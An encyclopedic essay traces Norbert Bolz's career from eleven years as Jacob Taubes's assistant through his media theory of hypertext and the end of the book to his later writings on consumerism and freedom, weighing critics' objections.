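# The career of Norbert Bolz, from student of Jacob Taubes to media theorist and columnist

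## Studies and apprenticeship with Jacob Taubes, up to 1992

Norbert Bolz, born in Ludwigshafen in 1953, is a German philosopher and media theorist. He was professor of communication theory in Essen from 1992 to 2002 and of media studies at the Technical University of Berlin from 2002 until he retired in 2018. Since then he has worked as a columnist and commentator. London Speaker Bureau promotes him as one of Germany's most combative intellectuals in *Prof. Dr. Norbert Bolz*. Before his professorships, he served a long apprenticeship at the Free University of Berlin, mostly under the philosopher of religion Jacob Taubes.

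A German academic career follows a sequence with no exact counterpart in Britain or America. After the doctorate, some graduates become an Assistent, a salaried junior scholar who teaches and works for one professor while qualifying for a chair. The qualification is the Habilitation, usually a second book, which universities traditionally required of anyone they appointed as professor. A scholar who has it may still spend years as a lecturer before a chair comes up. The Assistent stage matters most for Bolz, and English-speaking readers easily misjudge it. The philosopher Susan Neiman (2023), in *Longing for Reconciliation*, points out that Assistenten share almost nothing with American assistant professors except the lack of tenure. Professors hand much of their own work to their Assistenten, some of whom have written texts that appeared under the professor's name.

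Bolz studied philosophy, German, English and religious studies in Mannheim, Heidelberg and Berlin. The agency and the Karlsruhe arts centre ZKM, in its biographical entry *Norbert Bolz* (2017), both list these subjects and cities. Shorter notes often name only Berlin, where he took both his higher degrees.

### Jacob Taubes

Taubes (1923 to 1987) came from a Viennese family of rabbis and trained as a rabbi himself. His father took the family to Zurich in 1936, and Taubes wrote his doctorate there before moving to New York, then Jerusalem, and later becoming a professor at Columbia University. Sources give different dates for his arrival at the Free University. *History beyond the Ken* (Zolles, 2020) gives 1962, while others give 1966. His biographer Jerry Z. Muller explained the discrepancy to Vilius Kubekas in *Merchant of Ideas*, saying that Taubes first taught in Berlin in 1961 and then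 alternated between Berlin and Columbia for five years. He settled in Berlin in 1966 with two posts, one in Jewish studies and one in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which together let him teach almost any text he liked, religious or not.

Most of what Taubes taught goes back to his dissertation, *Occidental Eschatology* (1947), the only full book he wrote. Eschatology is the doctrine of the end of the world and what comes after it. Muller summarises the book as a continuous story in which Jewish and Christian movements that expected the end of the world run from antiquity through the Middle Ages, and their hopes then pass into secular forms such as Marxism. Taubes was offering the left a religious ancestry and telling believers that their traditions had a radical side which the orthodox had played down. He summed up the book's core idea in the German phrase *Zeit heißt Frist*,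 meaning that time is a term that runs out. If history is heading for an end, every existing order is provisional, and nobody owes it much loyalty. "I have no spiritual investment in the world as it is," he wrote in English in a late book on Schmitt.

This connects Taubes's other interests. He read the Apostle Paul as an antinomian, someone who believes that the coming of the Messiah has broken the authority of the law. He saw Walter Benjamin, the critic who died fleeing the Nazis in 1940, as a Marxist who thought of revolution in messianic terms. According to *Jerry Z. Muller*, Michael Maidan's review of the biography, Taubes gave a seminar in 1968 on Benjamin's theses on the philosophy of history.

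Carl Schmitt was an unusual interest for a Jewish professor on the left, because the jurist had supported the Nazi regime and never repented of it. Muller gave Kubekas several reasons for Taubes's attraction to him. Schmitt had claimed in 1922 that modern political concepts are secularized religious ones, which was close to Taubes's own thesis. Taubes also liked Schmitt's learning, shared his distaste for liberal, rule-bound, bourgeois life, and wanted to know how such a capable thinker could have sided with Hitler. So he taught Schmitt in his seminars, to students who would otherwise have ignored him.

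### Eleven years as Assistent

Bolz's own account of these years is short and dates from 2023. It appeared in *Wannsee*, an issue of the Zeitschrift für Ideengeschichte, a German quarterly for the history of ideas, in which ten contributors marked the centenary of Taubes's birth by discussing whether he had been a charlatan. Bolz writes that he was Taubes's Assistent for eleven years. If those years ran up to Taubes's death in March 1987, they began around 1976, when Bolz was in his early twenties, and he must have combined the post with work on at least one of his two theses.

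Bolz describes Taubes as tired, often ill, and always friendly to him. The great days of the student revolt, when Taubes triumphed in packed lecture halls, were over by the time the two met. Bolz says he knew of Taubes's darker side only from hearsay, and mostly after Taubes's death. This is a little hard to believe in full, because an Assistent would have had trouble missing the conflicts at the institute. By Maidan's account, the late 1970s were the years when colleagues in philosophy tried to force Taubes into retirement, and when he carried on a vicious feud with Michael Landmann, the philosopher who had helped bring him to Berlin. Taubes reported to Schmitt that the "civil war in the institute" was going merrily on, a line that Herbert Kopp-Oberstebrink quotes in *Landmann und Taubes*. Bolz explains that Taubes was friendly to him because he was a newcomer with no part in the old enmities.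 He also writes that countless contemporaries called Taubes demonic, scheming, even evil, and that there is no point in denying it.

Bolz does not say in the essay what his job involved. Maidan reports that Taubes relied on his assistants for many of his classes, was good at spotting rising talent, and supervised badly, leaving people who were writing dissertations and Habilitations without clear guidance. Neiman thinks American readers make too much of his reliance on assistants, since every German professor worked that way. Christoph Schulte, a student assistant from 1980 to 1983, recalls in the Zeitschrift für Ideengeschichte that Taubes hired him for his Greek, Latin and Hebrew and then sent him to find the recent literature on Paul. Schulte learned disciplined academic work by himself or from other teachers. He withdrew after 1983 because he wanted to work on subjects other than the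 ones Taubes had in mind for him, while Bolz, by his own account, stayed.

Bolz's agency, London Speaker Bureau, quotes him as remembering "eine Atmosphäre der Frechheit", an atmosphere of impudence, and adds that his time with Taubes shaped him decisively. The agency doesn't say where or when he used the words, and it has an interest in portraying his youth as rebellious. Still, the description fits what other people saw. The novelist Sibylle Lewitscharoff, who occasionally sat in on the seminars, remembers an excited room, students talking nonsense that Taubes did little to stop, and a professor delivering brilliant punchlines of doubtful truth. Neiman heard Taubes lecture on Nietzsche in Berlin in the 1980s. He quoted Heinrich Himmler, read out Nietzsche's most antisemitic passages, and asked the audience what those passages had to do with the gas chambers.

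Bolz's place in the wider circle is easier to document. In *Jacob der Lügner*, Magnus Klaue (2023) lists him among the younger scholars of an intellectual milieu that formed between Taubes, the scholar of religion Klaus Heinrich and the literary scholar Peter Szondi. Klaue describes this milieu as inventive, a place where people could research a hidden theory of radio in Kafka. But he argues that from the mid-1980s this freedom turned into arbitrariness and then into the fashion for French post-structuralism, until the line between research and imposture had blurred. Klaue doesn't accuse Bolz of anything in particular, and his complaint is really about today's universities.

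### Was Taubes a charlatan?

Bolz's answer to the journal's question is his fullest statement about his teacher. He defines an academic charlatan as someone who feigns knowledge he does not have. He says Taubes was suspected of this because he published very little and was the opposite of the learned German professor, whom nobody expects to be fascinating. Taubes fascinated people and had what Max Weber called charisma, in a particular form that Bolz describes with Nietzsche's phrase "the magic of the extreme".

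Bolz writes that Taubes was on the extreme left because he was an apocalyptic, not because he was a man of the left, and could therefore take people on the extreme right seriously. In Bolz's account, Taubes saw Schmitt as the apocalyptic of the other side, and both men despised liberalism and mediocrity. Bolz sums up Taubes's life as "always radical, never consistent", a phrase he also uses in his title.

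Bolz argues that Taubes was no impostor because an unmasked impostor loses his power to fascinate, whereas Taubes kept his even after specialists had shown many of his theses to be untenable. This defence is weaker than it looks, because Bolz himself defines an impostor as someone who fakes knowledge, and people can go on being fascinated by someone who does that. In the best-known story against Taubes, colleagues invented a medieval philosopher and asked him to place the man between Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus, which he promptly did. Neiman notes that Muller found four different groups of colleagues named as the pranksters, so the story may well be a legend. She adds that improvising such an answer would take a lot of real knowledge.

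Bolz ends by doubting that the fascination with Taubes will outlive those who knew him in person, since he left almost nothing in writing. Aleida Assmann, a scholar of cultural memory, takes a quite different view a few pages earlier, and she has the better evidence on this point. The lectures on Paul that Taubes gave weeks before his death were published as a book in 1993, which was translated into ten languages and started a run of books on Paul by European philosophers.

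### Adorno, then the extremists

Bolz wrote his dissertation under Taubes, on the aesthetics of Theodor W. Adorno (1903 to 1969), the leading philosopher of the Frankfurt School of Marxist-inspired social critics. Adorno held that serious art opposes society through its form more than through any message. He thought that a difficult work, by resisting the easy consumption that commercial culture has taught people to expect, keeps open the possibility of imagining that things could be different. Neither ZKM nor the agency says what Bolz made of this. Taubes seems unlikely to have pressed the topic on a student. According to Maidan, he had complained to the publisher Suhrkamp that Adorno and the historian Gershom Scholem, in editing Benjamin's letters, had played down the importance of Asja Lācis, a communist and for a time Benjamin's lover.

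The agency gives the title of Bolz's Habilitation thesis as *Philosophischer Extremismus zwischen den Weltkriegen* ("philosophical extremism between the world wars"). This is also the exact subtitle of his *Auszug aus der entzauberten Welt* (1989), a 190-page book that Fink published in Munich, so the book is almost certainly the thesis or a revision of it. Fink published an unchanged second edition in 1991, and Reinhard Mehring, later a biographer of Schmitt, reviewed the work the same year.

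Bolz calls the radical German thought of the interwar years "philosophical extremism". Librarians catalogued the book's second edition under Max Weber, Ernst Bloch, Carl Schmitt, Martin Heidegger and the Frankfurt School, as well as political theology, Marxism and conceptions of history. Bloch, a Marxist philosopher of utopia, and the Frankfurt School were on the left, while Schmitt and Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, so what unites these thinkers for Bolz can't be a political programme.

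Bolz's main title suggests a study of thinkers who refused to bear the disenchanted world and looked for a way out. "Disenchantment" is Weber's word for the modern condition, in which people believe that they could in principle master everything by calculation and that no mysterious powers are at work in the world. Weber thought an honest person had to bear this. *Auszug* means a departure, and it is also the German word for Israel's exodus from Egypt. Bloch looked to a utopia already stirring in the present, Schmitt to the sovereign decision that breaks through the legal routine, and Heidegger to a more original experience of being that science and technology had buried. Weber then belongs in the book because he described the condition the others wanted to escape.

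Taubes's friendship with Armin Mohler, a writer of the radical right, suggests an objection to grouping left and right together like this. Taubes liked to say of the two of them that extremes meet, at least in their opinion of the middle. The historian Danilo Scholz examines the friendship in the Zeitschrift für Ideengeschichte and finds that it worked as long as they were talking about the liberals they both despised, but reached a dead end once institutions were at stake. Mohler wanted to defend authority, ritual and taboo against the attack of the 1960s, while Taubes said he would be glad to see the existing institutions go under. A common enemy is also a weak basis for attributing a common philosophy to Bloch and Schmitt, who both wanted to leave the liberal order but would have led people in opposite directions.

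Klaue's objection is historical rather than logical. He writes that the "dangerous thinking" of the 1920s combined left-wing and right-wing hostility to democracy, and that National Socialism then corrupted it completely. Taubes knew this but tried to think as if he didn't. Whether the charge also applies to Bolz depends on how he treats the extremists he writes about, since a historian can describe a temptation without giving in to it. Admirers, at least, don't usually choose the word "extremism". In his 2023 essay, Bolz writes about the magic of the extreme from some distance, with affection for Taubes but no visible wish to join him.

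### Lecturer at the Free University

Taubes died on 21 March 1987. That year Bolz became a lecturer at the Free University, a post he held until 1992. Neither the agency nor ZKM dates the Habilitation, so it isn't clear whether Taubes lived to see it finished, but the book came out two years after his death.

The best evidence of Taubes's influence on Bolz's work in these years is its treatment of Schmitt. Bolz remarks that enthusiasm for Benjamin was common at the Free University at the time, but seeking out Schmitt as intensely was not. A young philosopher in West Berlin could also have encountered Bloch and the Frankfurt School almost anywhere, but a book that treats Schmitt alongside them in terms of political theology points to Taubes's seminar. Muller describes Taubes as a missing link between interwar radicals such as Bloch and later radicals, and Bolz's Habilitation is a study of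 that interwar generation.

Bolz's use of the word "exodus" may also reflect Taubes's influence. In one of his last interviews, Taubes said that philosophy had, in its own view, culminated with Hegel, and that only a way out of it remained. The connection is only suggestive, since Bolz had a degree in religious studies and could have drawn the word from the Book of Exodus without Taubes.

The evidence that Taubes influenced Bolz's manner, his impudence and independence of mind, comes mainly from Bolz's own recollections and statements by his agency. The influence is plausible, because Bolz watched Taubes provoke audiences for eleven years, but people often say this about charismatic teachers whether or not it's true. Bolz's interest in religion did last, and he returned to it in later books, including one on Luther.

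Media theory, the subject that made Bolz known, is the part of his work that owes the least to Taubes. Assmann observes that the digital age had not yet begun in Taubes's world, where people wrote letters and carried them to the post themselves. In 1992 the University of Essen gave Bolz a chair of communication theory in its faculty of art and design.

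## Professor of communication theory in Essen, 1992 to 2002

Bolz taught at Essen's institute for art and design studies, among designers and art historians rather than philosophers. ZKM lists his fields there as media theory, communication theory and design studies. Media theory asks how the technical means of communication shape thought and society, whatever message they carry. A short biography on the Mexican site of the publisher Herder says he led the institute, but this is doubtful because the text is in broken English, apparently a poor translation, and other accounts of the Essen years describe him only as a professor there.

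### From Adorno to the computer

Bolz turned to media theory after failing to get a job in philosophy. *In einer Welt der Simulation wird das Reale zur Obsession*, a conversation with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen from near the end of his time in Essen, contains his account. Taubes had been powerful in university politics, and his death left Bolz isolated. Hardly anyone read Bolz's Habilitation. He applied for philosophy posts without success and was out of work for more than two years. (He was also a lecturer at the Free University in this period, but in Germany the right to teach doesn't always bring a salary.) So he devoted himself to an old hobby, media theory, to which his friend Friedrich Kittler, a literary scholar, had introduced him. The resulting small book, *Theorie der neuen Medien* (1990), won him the chair. Bolz later called the talk of a "theory of the new media" boastful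 and said he had spent his first years in Essen trying to give it more substance.

He also had a philosophical reason to move. After years of working within the Frankfurt School, he had decided it was a dead end. Adorno criticised modern society as a closed system of harm, but that description ruled out the outside standpoint his criticism needed. Bolz compares this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The objection is old and doesn't by itself lead to an interest in computers. But anyone who accepts it loses the main reason for treating film and pop music as instruments of deception, and can start asking how they work.

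The 1990 book does this in three parts, which Lovink (1991) describes in *Theorie der neuen Medien*, a review named after the book. The first and longest part is about Nietzsche's writings on Wagner. Nietzsche complained that in Wagner's music the colour of the sound decides everything and it hardly matters what is sounding. Bolz takes the complaint as an accurate description of a new medium. Educated listeners had learned to follow a meaning, but Wagner's sound works directly on the body. In Bolz's account, this makes Wagner a forerunner of pop music and of Pink Floyd's stage shows.

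Bolz takes from Walter Benjamin the idea that film is a medium that retrains perception, which is missed when film is judged as a new form of art. He defends Benjamin on this point against Adorno, on whom he had written his dissertation. Benjamin's unfinished work on the Paris arcades, a mosaic of quotations and hypotheses, also gives him a model for nonlinear writing. The third part is about Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who described media as extensions of the human nervous system and held that the medium matters more than its content. Bolz extends this to ISDN, the digital telephone network of the time.

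Lovink liked that the book didn't give technology a new meaning, but noticed that Bolz jumps from the 1920s to the 1960s without explaining how the media came to be everywhere in the decades between.

### The end of the Gutenberg galaxy

In 1962 McLuhan named the culture formed by the printed book the Gutenberg galaxy and saw an age of electronics replacing it. Bolz's *Am Ende der Gutenberg-Galaxis* (1993) places the present at the end of that process. A review in the magazine Mediamatic summarizes his argument. Writing first let absent people take part in communication, and print then made written text the most important way of passing on information. Because a book has one author, a beginning and an end, readers came to expect the same unity from knowledge, and a situation now counts as understood once someone can tell it as a story with a conclusion. Drawing on the French philosopher Jacques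 Derrida, Bolz adds that a book gives the impression that its author is present and speaking plainly, although the reader has to interpret every line. It also hides how much it depends on other texts.

At each point in a line of print, a writer can add only one element and has to leave out all the others that might have gone there. Winkler (1997), in *Docuverse*, a critical study of German theories of the computer, shows that McLuhan, Bolz and several others build on this fact. A line can easily show what came before and after, and so cause and effect, but it is bad at showing many things that act on one another at once. Bolz concludes that the book is "the bottleneck of human communication", and that presenting such interactions without loss would require displaying several levels at the same time.

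Bolz takes his standard of complexity from Niklas Luhmann, the sociologist whose systems theory describes society as made of communications, not people. For Luhmann, a system is complex when it has too many elements for each to connect with every other, so it must always select which connections to make. Bolz treats the book as a system for processing information and concludes that it can no longer match the complexity of modern social systems. He also adopts Luhmann's claim that only communication, not human beings, can communicate. In *Das kontrollierte Chaos* (1994) he writes that two people in conversation are black boxes to each other and mistake this opacity for freedom. Wolfgang Eichhorn, in *Buchbesprechungen*, found this a rather thin account of communication. He compared Bolz's use of systems theory and chaos theory to what the musical *Kiss Me, Kate* does with Shakespeare.

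Bolz's remedy is hypertext, text in blocks with links between them, so that readers can choose their own path. With sound and images added, it becomes hypermedia, which takes pieces of information out of context and offers ways to recombine them. Bolz expected advanced versions to have "second-order links", or links between links. He argues that a theory of a complex subject describes relations between relations, so the software would have the same structure as the theory. This is the boldest step in the argument but also the weakest, because a link records only that two passages are related, and explaining how usually takes a sentence.

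One of his examples is Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which he calls hypertext before the word existed. Bolz mentions the book only briefly, but its structure illustrates his point. Wittgenstein wrote short numbered remarks that approach the same subjects from different sides. An early one imagines builders whose whole language is a few orders for stones. Some sixty remarks later he observes that games have no single feature in common, and much later he asks what it is to follow a rule. Each of these remarks bears on the other two. In print, the remark about the builders sits between two others, and the reader has to remember its connections to the rest. In a linked version, it would lead directly to the remarks on games and rules, without reducing them to footnotes or removing them from their context, as quotation does. A second-order link might then connect the two links,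 because both correct the same mistaken picture of how words get their meaning.

Bolz finds other books of this kind in Joyce, Benjamin, McLuhan, and Derrida's *Glas*, which prints columns on Hegel and Genet side by side. He thinks they are instructive because they fail, since their writers were trying to break out of the book while still writing one. Winkler quotes the passage and finds its mixture of name-dropping and arrogance almost unbearable. Bolz sees hypertext as a return, after the long interruption of print, to the medieval practice of surrounding the Torah and the Bible with annotations that led from one text to another. He valued the slip box, a scholar's cabinet of loose notes like the one Luhmann used, for a similar reason. It stores data without forcing them into a system or a sequence, he writes in a passage that appears in *Der Tod des Autors als Geburt des Editors*.

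Readers who find their own way still need someone to design the paths, which connects Bolz's argument to his chair in Essen. He saw the design of the interface, the part of the machine that the user sees and handles, as the main task for developers. He wanted them to study modern art because he thought it trains the senses for new kinds of perception. Mediamatic's reviewer found a problem with one of his models, the abstract painter Malevich. Bolz praises Malevich for looking down on the world like an eagle, yet he also holds that appearance and reality have become indistinguishable and that nobody can rise above them.

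### Kittler, Coy and the computer as a medium

According to Lovink's *Bolz* (1993), Bolz developed these ideas in a research project at Kassel that Kittler headed. Its members came from literature and philosophy, and few philosophy departments took any notice. The wider German debate of the 1990s was about whether the computer was a medium or only a calculating machine. It brought media theorists such as Bolz and Kittler together with computer scientists such as Wolfgang Coy, according to Wirth's *Computer-User Interface*. The title of Coy's 1995 essay, "Automat – Werkzeug – Medium", gives the sequence from automaton to tool to medium. Coy also wrote that "the global net is the computer", which moved attention from the single machine to the connections between machines.

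In 1994 Bolz, Kittler and the philosopher Georg Christoph Tholen edited the volume *Computer als Medium*. Bolz's introduction adds the computer to a series of blows to human pride. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin put humans among the animals, and Freud showed that they were not masters of their own minds. Bolz writes that artificial intelligence is now about to dispute their claim to thinking, their last proud possession. Wirth objects that Bolz never explains why imitating thought should make the computer a medium. The objection is fair, since people communicate through a medium, whereas a machine that thinks would be a rival or a partner.

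Kittler had a more exact answer. He started from Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which describes a machine that reads and writes symbols on a strip of paper. He saw this machine as a typewriter reduced to its basic principle and as the model for every later computer. He cared most about what happens below the screen. According to Mediamatic, in the essays of *Draculas Vermächtnis* he pointed to the processor's privilege levels, which control what a program may do, and concluded that power sits inside the supposedly democratic machine, which gives users what they need rather than what they want.

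Bolz openly stayed on the surface, asking in *Das kontrollierte Chaos* who says that depth is more important than the superficial. In Lovink (1996), *Interview with Hartmut Winkler*, Winkler said that Kittler was trying to recover what society had written into its technology and then forgotten, while Bolz had turned to open approval, with reactionary political implications. Winkler doesn't argue for the political charge in the interview, but Eichhorn's review gives it some support. In Bolz's account of politics, it hardly matters whether a politician who has done wrong resigns, because the system will carry on in the same way, which would leave voters with little reason to hold anyone to account.

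### Winkler's objection

Winkler was a former programmer, and *Docuverse* contains the most substantial case against the Gutenberg argument. He first objects that Bolz sets the computer directly against writing and ignores photography, film and television. Pictures had ended the privilege of writing long before the computer, and Bolz's search for "a medium of simultaneous presentation" could well describe a search for pictures. Winkler asks why 150 years of technical images had not met the need. He also notices that the argument tells a simple story of progress, in which problems grow and better media arrive in time to solve them, which is odd because Bolz thinks that linear stories about history are finished.

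He then questions whether the narrowness of writing was ever a defect. The media philosopher Vilém Flusser had described writing as an attack on images, which were rich but blurred. If Flusser was right, people chose linear writing because it restricts them. Language itself isn't linear in any case, because a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and these form a net in the memory of everyone who speaks the language. A text is a path through that net, and a reader who follows it can draw on the surrounding net at each step. On this view, the network already existed in people's heads, and the promise of the computer was to move it outside.

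Winkler told Lovink that the web therefore looked to him more like a resurrection of the Gutenberg galaxy than its end, since written text was growing rapidly after a century of images. Bolz could quite easily answer that McLuhan's galaxy was the culture of print, not of all writing. Changeable, linked text on a screen does resemble an annotated manuscript more than a printed page. He might add that pictures show many things at once but can't state how they are related, while hypermedia can do both. Winkler anticipates that reply and doubts that any one system will have all the strengths of the others.

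Bolz's position shifted toward Winkler's. He told Pörksen that old media don't die but take on a new function, compensating people for the strain of new media. Once e-mail is normal, he argued, a handwritten letter becomes a love letter whatever its content. The book becomes mainly a means of orientation rather than a store of knowledge, because it presents a subject with a beginning, a climax and an end. He says no other medium reduces complexity in this way. In 1993 he had considered the book a bottleneck because of this same property. His later view is better, but it gives up the claim that linear text is simply inadequate to a complex world.

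### Nothing outside the media

Bolz also revised his views on reality. In *Eine kurze Geschichte des Scheins* (1991) he had written that simulation was absorbing the real and making questions of true and false pointless. When Pörksen read this back to him, he disowned it as cloudy prose in the manner of the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. He now held that there is no "beyond" of the media and never has been, and that people have always understood the world through scripts from books, newspapers or television. In Bolz's view, the writer Peter Handke, who travelled to wartime Serbia to see for himself, had only exchanged one medium for another.

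Pörksen asked how anyone could know this if all knowledge comes through media. Bolz told him to treat it as an empirical claim and look for a counterexample, an experience that was plainly pure and direct. But he added that he had always managed to trace such experiences back to a script. If every proposed counterexample can be traced to a script, nothing could refute the claim, so it isn't empirical.

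The two men tested the idea on Tom Kummer, a journalist who had invented interviews with celebrities for the magazine of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and then defended himself with media theory. Bolz said that in epistemological terms Kummer was right that readers can't tell a forged interview from a real one, since real interviews are also artificial. But in everyday life, he said, people must condemn Kummer, because nobody could live with journalists who might be making everything up, and because a source that loses trust is finished. Pörksen replied that all journalists shape their material, but a forger knows he is contradicting what he believes to be true. Bolz found the distinction uninteresting. Pörksen has the stronger case, because whether a conversation took place is a matter of fact, and Kummer's inventions were discovered.

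### The forecasts of the 1990s

Bolz was broadly right about links. Eichhorn reports that in 1994, when few people outside universities had used the web, he predicted that hyperlinks would connect all information directly and set each piece in a multimedia whole. He was also right that interface design would become central to computing. But second-order links never became part of ordinary reading. A web link points one way, from one page to another. Search engines do calculate with the pattern of links between pages, but readers don't see this.

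His remark about machines and thinking has held up better than once seemed likely. In 1997 Winkler wrote that artificial intelligence research had moved away from its ambition to simulate natural language, but computers now hold conversations and compete with people at a great deal of intellectual work.

Bolz's prediction of the end of the book is harder to judge. Print lost its position as the main store of knowledge, much as he expected, and *Das digitale Zeitalter* (2022) notes that writers still often start from this idea when they describe the digital transformation. But people, including Bolz, went on writing and reading long linear arguments. Eichhorn had already been amused by the contradiction in Bolz's *Das kontrollierte Chaos* (1994), in which a prophet of hypertext quotes constantly but gives no proper references, the links that books have always had. Bolz also remarks in the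 336-page book that reading a book really takes too much time (p. 120).

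## The chair of media studies at TU Berlin, 2002 to 2018

Bolz left Essen for the Technical University of Berlin in the winter semester of 2002/03. He ran the media studies section of its Institute of Language and Communication and held the chair in media studies and media consulting ("Medienwissenschaft/Medienberatung"). The top of London Speaker Bureau's sheet on Bolz lists him as a professor at the Free University from 2012, but the biography below gives TU Berlin and 2002, which ZKM and a TU Berlin press release confirm.

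### Teaching media consultants

TU Berlin offered a degree in media consulting before Bolz arrived. The title of its brochure *Hauptstudiengang Diplom-Medienberatung (mit fachwissenschaftlicher Vertiefung)* (1998) describes the degree as an advanced course with a specialisation in an academic subject. The Hauptstudium was the second half of the old German Diplom, so the course was probably meant for students who had already done their basic studies in another field. TU Berlin published a new brochure, *Medienberatung* (2002), the year Bolz took over.

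The press release on his appointment, TU Berlin's *Die menschliche Aufmerksamkeit ist die knappste Ressource* (2003), best describes what these students were supposed to learn. Bolz's practical examples are how to make a political programme that interests people today, how to keep viewers watching, and how long a sequence of pictures should last. A media consultant, then, advises people who want their message to reach an audience. The title of the release, "Human attention is the scarcest resource", explains why anyone would pay for this advice. The number of channels had grown enormously, but viewers had no more hours in the day.

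Bolz said that he wanted to take stock of the media rather than judge them morally, and that structure interested him more than content or technical development. This approach suits a consultant, who can use the same knowledge for any client. It also leaves out whether a political programme is true or fair, which a consultant with political clients will eventually have to consider.

Bolz announced that he would work on media theory, in cooperation with philosophers of technology and scholars of culture and communication, and on the computer simulation of social systems. In such simulations, a researcher gives many simulated actors simple rules and observes what they produce together. This work had no visible influence on the books for which he is known. A third interest, research on trends and the future, mattered more. Bolz was convinced that the development of new media shows how a culture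 is developing. Someone who believes this can write about religion, politics or the family and still see it as part of the same subject as television and the internet.

In 2005 his students organised a series of public talks called "funkkontakt", with Bolz as patron and regular guest. At one of them he was to discuss how to recognise trends with a former head of Universal Music in Germany, according to an announcement on idw, a news service for universities and research institutes. The business magazine brand eins supported the project, and the carmaker Skoda provided a chauffeur service for important guests. Another announcement on idw calls Bolz one of the leading thinkers supplying politics and business with ideas. The description fits the career he was making, though it comes from his own university.

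The Diplom in media consulting didn't last in the form Bolz had taken over. In 2005 TU Berlin promised the state government that it would convert all its courses, including this one, to bachelor's and master's degrees by the end of 2009, according to a document held by the Akkreditierungsrat, the German accreditation council.

### Shopping as an antidote to fanaticism

Bolz's newspaper essays show how far his subject had widened. In March 2004 he wrote in the Berlin daily taz about Jürgen Habermas, the most prominent heir of the Frankfurt School, who was taking a growing interest in the truths of Christianity. The essay's introduction suggests that Habermas's theory had phantom pains where religion used to be. In May 2005 Bolz wrote about Chancellor Gerhard Schröder and Foreign Minister Joschka Fischer, who in his view had brought the art of staging into German politics. Political staging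 is a subject one might expect from a media theorist, but the Habermas essay is closer to what Bolz had learned from Taubes.

*Das konsumistische Manifest* (2002), the book that marks the change, came out in the year Bolz moved to Berlin. The publisher's description starts with two shocks, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the electronic edition, *Das konsumistische Manifest* (2022), the chapter headings run from "The Thesis" through terror, war and money to consumption and love. Bolz argues that consumption is a peaceful rival to fanatical belief, and he calls consumerism the immune system of world society against the virus of fanatical religion.

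Bolz's argument depends on the observation that people in rich countries already have most of what they need. He writes that the capitalist economy would have collapsed long ago if they bought only what they need. Companies therefore have to sell things that are really invisible, and customers bring them needs that people once took to art and religion. In *Ich shoppe, also bin ich*, a review for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Friebe (2002) quotes both passages and agrees that modern shopping is a search for identity. Bolz says marketing's task is to help people put together stories about themselves that they can identify with.

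A militant religion also offers a story and a place in it, so it competes with the brands for the same people. But it may require its followers to kill or die, whereas consumers only have to pay for their story and can change it next season.

Librarians index the book under René Girard, the French theorist of imitation. Girard held that people want things because other people want them, which makes them rivals and can lead to bloodshed. Consumer goods reduce this danger because a factory can make another pair of the shoes that a neighbour envies. Luhmann had made a similar point about money. When someone pays for a scarce thing, the others who wanted it usually let him take it, but they might have fought him for it if he hadn't paid.

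Bolz also explains why protest against consumption tends to become something people can buy. He borrows Luhmann's term "re-entry", which describes a distinction reappearing inside one of the two things it separates. The mainstream was once opposed to the subculture, but now it contains subcultures and sells them. A company can even suggest to its customers that they are conspiring with it against the market. Bolz thinks the left should stop writing sentimental black books of capitalism and reconsider how markets civilise people. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce between nations softens manners, and Bolz applies the idea to shopping.

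Friebe calls the result an apologia for consumption and finds the title misleading, because a manifesto demands change and this one only shows what already exists. This doesn't surprise him, since he thinks systems theory pictures society as a well-oiled machine on autopilot. He also extends Bolz's point about protest by imagining Buy Nothing Day, the annual boycott of shopping, sponsored by Nike. The joke exposes a weakness in Bolz's argument. If every protest against the market proves how well the market absorbs protest, no protest could count as evidence against him. His theory of media scripts had the same weakness.

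The attacks that open the book also pose a problem for its thesis. Three of the four hijacker pilots had lived and studied in Hamburg, a rich city with plenty of shopping, and became more radical there. Bolz could reply that an immune system protects a population without saving every patient. Very few people in consumer societies become terrorists, but most people in poor and devout societies don't either. To show that shopping makes the difference, he would have to separate its effect from those of wealth, policing and the rule of law, which usually come with it.

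### The freedom that people do not love

*Die ungeliebte Freiheit: Ein Lagebericht* (2010), or "Unloved Freedom: A Report on the Situation", is a 169-page book that librarians list under freedom, political philosophy and the welfare state. Bolz claims that people in modern democracies find freedom a burden and are glad when a caring state relieves them of it.

The classic version of the argument comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, who warned in 1840 of a mild, providing power that would keep its citizens in permanent childhood. Freedom here means that people decide for themselves and live with the consequences. This is tiring, and also frightening because those who choose badly have nobody else to blame, so security is much easier to like. A state that offers security may begin with misfortunes that nobody chose, such as illness. But once everyone shares the costs, everyone also has an interest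 in how the others live, such as whether they smoke or save for old age, and the state starts to guide them. Each measure is well meant and makes life a little easier, so hardly anyone resists, and people slowly lose the habit of running their own lives. Tocqueville thought this danger was so hard to see because it doesn't require a tyrant.

The book won Bolz the Tractatus prize in 2011. The association behind the Philosophicum Lech, an annual philosophy meeting in an Austrian ski resort, founded the prize in 2009 for outstanding essays. Private sponsors help fund it. At 25,000 euros, it is among the richest book prizes in the German-speaking countries, according to si-kommunikation's press release about a later winner, *Tractatus Preisträger 2016 ist Hartmut Rosa* (2016).

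Defenders of the welfare state usually answer this argument by saying that poverty also takes away freedom. "Necessitous men are not free men," Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1944. The economist Amartya Sen later built a theory on the same idea, measuring freedom by what people are able to do. A cleaner who can't afford a week without wages isn't free to leave a bad employer, and unemployment pay gives her that freedom without taking any decision away from her. Bolz's complaint is therefore stronger against rules that steer behaviour than against insurance, a difference that is lost when the argument is about "the welfare state" as a whole.

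In the summer of 2010, Schulz (2010) attacked Bolz over the freedom to say what one thinks, in *Der Bürger lässt die Maske fallen*. Bolz had written in the newspaper Tagesspiegel that many academics and journalists only pretend to be left-wing, in order to survive in their institutions. He had also named a syndrome after Thilo Sarrazin, a politician notorious for his remarks about immigrants and people on benefits. In Schulz's satirical reply, Bolz, an avowed conservative, had somehow escaped the mass executions and was eking out a pitiful existence as a professor at TU Berlin, in constant fear of being punished with a seat on the board of the Bundesbank, where Sarrazin sat. The satire is effective against any suggestion that Bolz himself was a victim, but less so against his general claim, since a professor with a job for life has far less to fear from his colleagues than a junior scholar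 on a short contract.

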